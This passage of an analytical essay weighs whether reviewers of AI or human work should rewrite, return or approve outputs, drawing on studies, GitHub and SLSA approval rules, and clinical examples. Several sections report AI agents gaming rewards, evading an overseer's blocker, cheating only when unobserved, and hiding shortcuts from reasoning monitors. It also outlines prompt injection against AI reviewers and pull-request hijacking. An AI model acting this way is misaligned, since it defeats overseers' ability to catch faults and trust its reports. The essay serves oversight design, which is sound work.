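Some newer designs also keep the filter. *FAITH* (2026) adds no safety term to the task reward and lets the learner adapt to the filter's interventions. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), robots learn to "cooperate with the filter" and avoid unnecessary overrides, because an override can interrupt their task. That gives them a reason to avoid unsafe actions even without an explicit penalty. A model that writes text has no such reason if rewrites don't reduce its reward.

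The proof also assumes a filter that catches every dangerous action, always repairs it successfully and never changes a safe one. No text reviewer described so far comes close to this. The guarantee also no longer applies if a company trains a producer with one reviewer and later switches to another.

Some similar evidence comes from language models. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) compared three ways of making a model safer by training it with a safety guardrail in its context. The method with the highest average reward during training, 0.855, produced no improvement on new tests run without the guardrail. The other two averaged 0.793 and 0.784 but did produce improvements on those tests.

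A guardrail in the context influences an answer before the model writes it, whereas a rewriting reviewer changes the answer afterward. The first method also used 1,000 training prompts, while the others used 30. But the result shows that a high score with a safeguard in place can be poor evidence of how the model behaves without it.

### When a person does the blocking

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tested human oversight of agents learning to play Atari games. For about four and a half hours, a person watched each game, blocked any "catastrophic" move, substituted a safe one and gave the agent a penalty. A second program, the Blocker, then learned to imitate the person and took over.

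In Pong, the Blocker prevented every catastrophe, defined as moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen. But the agent kept attempting them, about once in 80 episodes even after it had mastered the game. When the researchers switched off further learning and made the agent always choose the move it favoured most, the attempts stopped. They concluded that the agent kept forgetting what it had learned about avoiding catastrophes and having to relearn it.

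This fits the formula above, in which the push against a bad action weakens as the action becomes rare. A penalty can make a failure uncommon without removing it, so the overseer is still needed. The weakening doesn't depend on the type of model, so it also applies to today's models, which are very different from a 2017 game player.

People who train robots still face the same choice about what to record. According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), the RLIF method treats the moment a person takes over a robot as a negative reward, so the person's own actions needn't be very good, while HIL-SERL stores the person's corrective actions as examples to learn from. RLIF would suit a reviewer who is better at spotting faults than at fixing them.

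### When a penalty teaches hiding

A producer that is penalised for interventions can avoid the penalty by making fewer mistakes or by hiding them better. In Road Runner, another of the Atari games, the agent could score more points by deliberately dying at the right moment and replaying the first level. Saunders and colleagues counted these deaths as catastrophes, and an early version of the Blocker stopped the usual way of dying. After about 16 million frames, the agent found a spot at the top of the screen where it could die because the Blocker didn't detect the danger. Its death rate then rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight.

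*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) shows that what an agent learns also depends on the learning algorithm. In the paper's test, an agent could do a task honestly or exploit a flaw for an extra point. A supervisor first ran the agent in a simulation and cancelled the real attempt if the agent cheated there.

One algorithm tried many versions of the agent and kept whichever earned the most reward, producing an agent that behaved honestly in the simulation and cheated in reality. Another, Q-learning, did not account for the supervisor. Its agent cheated in both places, and the supervisor kept stopping it. Each algorithm's result was the same in all 100 training runs. Langlois and Everitt consider the Q-learning agent arguably preferable, despite its lower reward, because it made the flaw obvious.

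Google has reported a similar effect in a language model. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating, such as code written only to pass the tests. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for such shortcuts accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

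During training, words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features of its solutions that suggest cheating became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who read only the reasoning might have wrongly concluded that the model had become more honest.

If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. Unmentioned shortcuts would have risen from about 11 to 46, while openly mentioned ones fell only from about 89 to 80. This calculation is rough, because suspicious features aren't the same as confirmed shortcuts, but it suggests that most of the 61% drop came from a change in vocabulary.

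In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the grader, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at a roughly constant rate. That is good evidence that the penalty caused the model's silence about them, although this was one small run and not part of any released model. OpenAI researchers had seen the same effect in an experiment described in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025), where heavy pressure on a model's written reasoning led it to hide its intentions while it continued to cheat.

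Google's accident is not a direct test of penalising a producer when its reviewer rewrites its work. A model can stop mentioning a shortcut and still take it, but a producer can't tell the patient "every four hours" without the reviewer seeing it. It can write something vaguer, such as "take regularly as needed", which a reviewer looking for wrong numbers may pass. The risk is greatest for faults the reviewer recognises by their wording, because the producer can change the wording and keep the fault.

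## When should a reviewer be allowed to rewrite, and under what rules?

A reviewer who finds "every four hours" in a draft reply that should say "every six hours" can return the reply to the producer, or suggest the correction and let the producer apply it. The reviewer can also correct the reply, either after recording a verdict on the original or before sending the corrected version to a second approver. The quickest option is to correct the reply and approve it alone.

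| Design | Independent check on the final version | Record of the original failure | Delay | Likely failure when people are busy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject and return to the producer | Yes, because the reviewer reads each new draft | The rejection usually leaves a trace | A full extra round | The reviewer lets small faults through to avoid another round |
| Suggest changes that the producer applies | Yes, if the producer reads the suggestion | The suggestion shows the fault | Until the producer responds | The producer accepts without reading |
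| Record a verdict first, then rewrite | None on the rewritten words | Strong, if the system saves the original with the verdict | Almost none | The reviewer fills in the verdict carelessly |
| Rewrite and send to a second approver | Yes | Only if the system saves the original | Until the second approver responds | The second approver skims |
| Rewrite and approve alone | None on the rewritten words | Only if the system saves the original | None | Nobody notices if the reviewer's edits get worse |

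A company can combine a recorded verdict with any of the other designs. The verdict helps people evaluate and train the producer, but it doesn't check the rewrite. It should also come from a separate request, before any mention of a repair. In Jin and Chen's experiment, the models always gave their verdict before their fix, but some still rejected sound programs more often when the request also required a fix.

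If a reviewer returns work instead of rewriting it, the fault may go unfixed. According to GitHub's *Approving a pull request with required reviews*, a reviewer who requests changes can block a merge until that same reviewer approves, if the project's rules require pull requests. But GitHub's *About protected branches* says that anyone with write access can dismiss the objection if the reviewer is away. A team in a hurry could therefore merge the code with the fault still in it.

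Researchers have tested parts of these designs, but nobody seems to have compared all five on the same outputs. The best evidence on rewriting alone comes from Xiang and colleagues, who counted how many programs reviewers fixed and how many they broke when nobody checked the rewrites. Verma and colleagues compared returning answers to their producer with giving them to a separate rewriter, but the same evaluator guided the repairs and graded them. Guey and Bougault found that producers usually accept valid corrections, but did not test invalid ones.

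The evidence for a second approver is indirect and comes mainly from the small trial of nurses' double-checks. The case for recording a verdict before rewriting rests mostly on reasoning. Xiang and colleagues recommended this order but did not test it. Most of the table's last column also rests on reasoning.

### Adding bad code to a colleague's good code

Software teams restrict who may approve an edit, partly because attackers could otherwise approve their own malicious changes. Suppose a project requires one approval from someone other than the author of a pull request. Ana opens a pull request containing good code, and Ben adds a malicious change to it and then approves it. The project's records show code from Ana and an approval from Ben, which satisfies the rule, but only Ben has read his change.

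An honest reviewer who corrects a reply and approves it follows the same steps as Ben, so a rule that stops Ben will also slow down the honest reviewer.

Ana could also be the attacker, getting Ben's approval for good code and then replacing it with bad code before merging. The Open Source Security Foundation's guideline *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved* calls this a "just-in-time attack". A hasty edit after approval can also let in ordinary bugs. The guideline rates the lack of a re-approval requirement as a low-severity problem.

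GitHub has an optional setting for each version of the attack. The first cancels existing approvals whenever the code changes, which stops Ana but not Ben, because he can approve again after making his edit. The second requires approval from someone other than the person who made the latest push (upload of changes). This stops Ben, and according to GitHub's announcement it applies even where a project requires no other approvals. Houwing points out in *What's GitHub's new require approval of the most recent push policy all about?* that a reviewer who applies some suggestions to the code must then find another person to review them.

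The latest-push rule still has a gap. If Ana corrects a typo after Ben's edit, the latest push is hers, so Ben's approval counts again. Ana may have read Ben's change first, but the rule doesn't require it. GitHub describes the rule as a compromise for complex pull requests with many reviewers, and recommends cancelling old approvals for teams worried about "hijacked" pull requests. To stop both attacks, a team needs both settings and should apply them to administrators, who are exempt by default.

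According to GitLab's *Merge request approval settings*, projects on that rival service can close the gap with a setting that bars everyone who has added commits from approving work that is "partially their own". This setting is off by default, so a GitLab reviewer can normally edit a colleague's code and approve the result. Even with the setting on, if someone else rebases the code (replays the changes on top of a newer version), that person can replace Ben as the recorded committer, and Ben may again be able to approve his own change.

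Approvals also have to apply to the exact content that goes out. Until 2023, a GitHub user could make unreviewed changes to a protected branch by preparing the final merge on their own computer. GitHub now rejects such a merge unless its contents exactly match those of the merge GitHub would have made.

A company that lets its reviewer rewrite content could copy these rules fairly easily. Its system would tie each approval to one exact text, cancel the approval if anyone changed a character, and reject approval from anyone who wrote part of that text. The last rule requires a record of who wrote each word, and a full log would already contain one.

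### Who counts as a second person?

A rule requiring two parties doesn't help much if one of them controls the other. GitHub, for example, doesn't count a person's approval of code they asked Copilot to write. Otherwise someone could ask Copilot to write a malicious change and then approve it as if it were a colleague's work.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a standard for preventing tampering with software before it reaches users. Its threat list includes the same problem, described as one actor controlling several accounts, commonly by taking control of a robot account. SLSA suggests barring robots from contributing or reviewing code, or requiring more human reviews when they do.

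In November 2025, SLSA (2025) released version 1.2 of the standard, which added a Source Track with rules on writing and reviewing code. At the track's highest level, SLSA's *Source* requires "two or more trusted persons" to agree to each change before it enters a protected branch. They can be the uploader and a reviewer, or two reviewers. The requirement covers the final version, so someone must also review any changes made during the review.

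A reviewer can be allowed to rewrite content as long as someone else also approves the new version. For example, if Ben changes Ana's code while reviewing it, Ana has to read and accept his change before two people have agreed to the final version.

In SLSA, a "trusted person" is a human whom the organisation has authorised, so an approval from an AI reviewer such as Copilot can't count as one of the two people required. If an AI model writes the code, two people have to agree to it. The standard is unclear about whether the person who asked the model for the code counts as its uploader, and so as one of the two.

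However, an organisation may give a "trusted robot" a permanent exemption, even from two-party review. The standard's examples are Dependabot, which updates the outside software that a project uses, and programs that move code between projects. A trusted robot may act only in explicitly defined situations, and no single person may be able to influence its identity or its code. An AI reviewer might not qualify if a single developer can rewrite its instructions, though the definition doesn't mention instructions.

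The same problem can arise between AI agents. Suppose a reviewing agent rewrites a reply and then writes the prompt for a second agent, explaining the change and asking for approval. The two agents have separate accounts, but the first strongly influences the second's verdict. The company should write the second agent's prompt itself and show that agent the original and final versions without the reviewer's explanation, to avoid the primed checks that were so common in the children's hospital.

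### What the extra check costs

SLSA took some time to require a fresh review after every change. An early draft left out this requirement because, according to SLSA, the loss of productivity seemed too great. A later version, *Threats & mitigations*, warned that cancelling approvals adds "substantial friction" and let organisations accept the risk, cancel earlier approvals, or keep them and have someone review at least the last revision.

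SLSA 1.2 began requiring review of the final version, but only at its highest level. It also describes a stricter optional control for projects with the greatest security needs, under which every required reviewer must approve again after any change. SLSA allows the same people to approve again, so a reviewer who has already read most of the code doesn't have to be replaced.

Meta has measured a related downside. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues, July 2025) describes a tool that reads a reviewer's comment on a piece of code and writes a fix. Two randomised trials in late 2024 compared reviews with and without these fixes. In the first, reviewers saw each fix below their comment. In the second, the fix was expanded for the code's author but collapsed for reviewers, who could still open it.

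| Change compared with no AI fixes | Reviewers saw the fixes | Fixes collapsed for reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Time the code spent in review | +5.5% | +0.4% |
| Time reviewers spent looking at it | +6.7% | +1.2% |
| Total time from submission to closing | +3.0% | +0.3% |

The first two increases in the first trial were statistically significant, but none in the second were. Reviewers said they had felt compelled to check the AI's fixes before accepting the code. Authors used the fixes about as often when they were collapsed, applying them for 10.7% of the comments that called for a fix in the first trial and 10.5% in the second.

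Maddila and colleagues' conclusion that the new layout solved the problem is plausible, but the second trial does not rule out a slowdown almost as large as the one in the first trial. Its p-value of 0.86 for time in review implies a 95% interval of roughly −4% to +5%. The two trials also ran in different weeks, and nobody randomly assigned engineers to the layouts.

More importantly, the trials measured time, not missed faults. The extra minutes in the first trial may have been worthwhile if reviewers caught bad fixes. In the second trial, reviewers may have missed more faults or fewer, and the results don't show which.

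Maddila and colleagues say reviewers should "perhaps not" fix authors' code, because doing so slows reviews and adds to the work of experienced staff. Google, by contrast, has reviewers see and approve the AI's fix before the author does. It has published how often reviewers approved fixes, but not how much time this took.

The trials provide some support for letting the producer apply suggested changes, but little evidence about reviewers who write the fix themselves. Someone who already knows the right dose might correct it faster than they could check an AI's correction.

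### Could several AI agents do the approving?

If people are too slow or too busy to check every rewrite, other AI agents could do it. *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) argues that agents should replace compulsory human review for most code. Agents write code faster than people can read it, so the review queue grows. Reviewers under pressure then approve code because it looks right and passes its tests. In this proposal, people would still approve high-risk changes, unusual designs and code for which the law holds a named person responsible.

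Monperrus accepts that an AI reviewer may silently approve a fault, and recommends requiring several independent agents, possibly with different models and prompts, to all agree before sign-off. Agents should also be able to answer "I don't know", which would bring in a person.

The paper is an argument and contains no new experiment. It claims that people rubber-stamp code written by agents, but the source it cites is from 2015, before such agents existed. Biro and colleagues' study, in which doctors missed about two-thirds of the faulty AI drafts, is better evidence. Much of the paper's evidence about ability comes from agents fixing software problems, which is a different skill from judging someone else's work. In Xiang and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.5 wrote mostly working programs, but its reviews made Claude's programs worse overall.

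Monperrus also counts it as an advantage that an agent can find a problem, fix it, run the tests and finish the review without involving a person. The reviewer then rewrites and approves the code alone. This is consistent with the call for independent agreement only if the other agents also examine the fix.

The main weakness of agreement between agents is that they may share blind spots. Monperrus warns that when models from one family both write and review code, the reviewer may miss the vulnerabilities the writer tends to create. Suppose three agents each miss 20% of faults, and all three must approve. If their misses are unrelated, a fault gets past all of them 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of the time. But if half of each agent's misses are faults that all three misunderstand, about 10% of faults get through, and adding a fourth agent with the same misunderstanding would barely help.

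Requiring agreement also increases false rejections. If each agent wrongly rejects 5% of sound outputs and their mistakes are unrelated, the three together will block about 14% of them. If every blocked output goes to a rewriter, more sound outputs will be rewritten unnecessarily, which becomes more harmful as producers improve.

For security checks, Monperrus suggests using models that specialise in finding vulnerabilities. A person might still catch some faults that models miss, because people make different mistakes, even if that person misses more faults overall. A company could test this by giving several models and a few people the same set of planted faults, then counting how many faults both reviewers in each pair missed.

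Agents are also open to prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions to the reviewer inside the content. Monperrus notes that no defence fully solves this, which is a good reason to limit a reviewer's powers. An attacker who takes over a reviewer that only gives verdicts can get a bad output approved. If the reviewer can also rewrite, the attacker can add new harmful content to a good output as well.

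### When rewriting is worth the risk

For an ordinary fault, the best default is probably for the reviewer to suggest a change. The producer learns from the reviewer and has a chance to notice a bad correction, and the exchange leaves a record. There are four main reasons to let the reviewer do more.

One reason to let a reviewer rewrite is to avoid the delay of another round. At Meta, reviews took a median of 2.5 hours from the time an author submitted the code, and about a quarter took more than a day, according to Maddila and colleagues. If one person has to write the next draft and another has to read it, a one-word correction can take hours. This reason is much weaker when the producer is a model, because it can write another draft in seconds.

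Urgent harm is a stronger reason. Suppose a patient has been given the wrong dosing interval and is about to take another tablet, and the only doctor available is the one writing the correction. The doctor should send it immediately and ask a colleague to check it as soon as possible. If the correction is wrong, the check will at least limit how long the patient relies on it.

The invented figures from the comparison of self-checking and independent checking give a rough idea of when to wait for a second approver. If a reviewer introduces a fault in ten of every 100 rewrites, about six faulty rewrites get out under self-approval and about three with a second approver. Waiting therefore prevents about three faulty replies per 100 rewrites, and is worthwhile unless the delay would cause more than three equally serious harms. In an emergency, the reviewer can also write a shorter message, such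 as "Don't take another tablet until we call you", which has fewer details to get wrong than a new set of instructions.

Mechanical edits, such as removing a patient's phone number from a reply, may not need a second approver, because software can check that nothing else changed. But any exception for harmless edits needs a precise definition. In an example from SLSA, a company exempts documentation from two-person review and identifies documentation by its file extension. An attacker then avoids review by naming a malicious program help.md.

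An exemption for "minor edits" would be easy to abuse, because the reviewer decides what is minor. It is safer to list the permitted changes and have software enforce the list. This can still go wrong, since a program that removes every phone number will also remove a clinic's emergency line. Where software can't check an edit, a short signed note, like those Linux kernel maintainers add, would at least identify who made it.

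Some producers also can't repair their own faults. In Verma and colleagues' test, the original models often failed to bring their answers up to standard even with feedback, while a separate safety model nearly always succeeded, though its answers were less useful. Returning such an answer repeatedly wastes time and gives the reviewer more chances to pass a bad one by mistake. After one or two failed attempts, the reviewer could write the answer instead. Someone else should then approve it, because the reviewer has become its producer.

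Having a second person approve each rewrite needn't double the work. If a clinic's reviewer reads 1,000 replies and rewrites only the 80 they find faulty, the second approver has 80 to read. If the reviewer polishes every reply, the second approver has 1,000 to read and will probably start to skim. Limiting unnecessary rewrites therefore also helps keep the second check careful.

Reviewers will be tempted to use the emergency route on busy days because it is the fastest. The clinic should log and count each use, and have someone check every reply sent this way afterwards. If reviewers treat a third of their corrections as emergencies, the clinic probably has too few second approvers.
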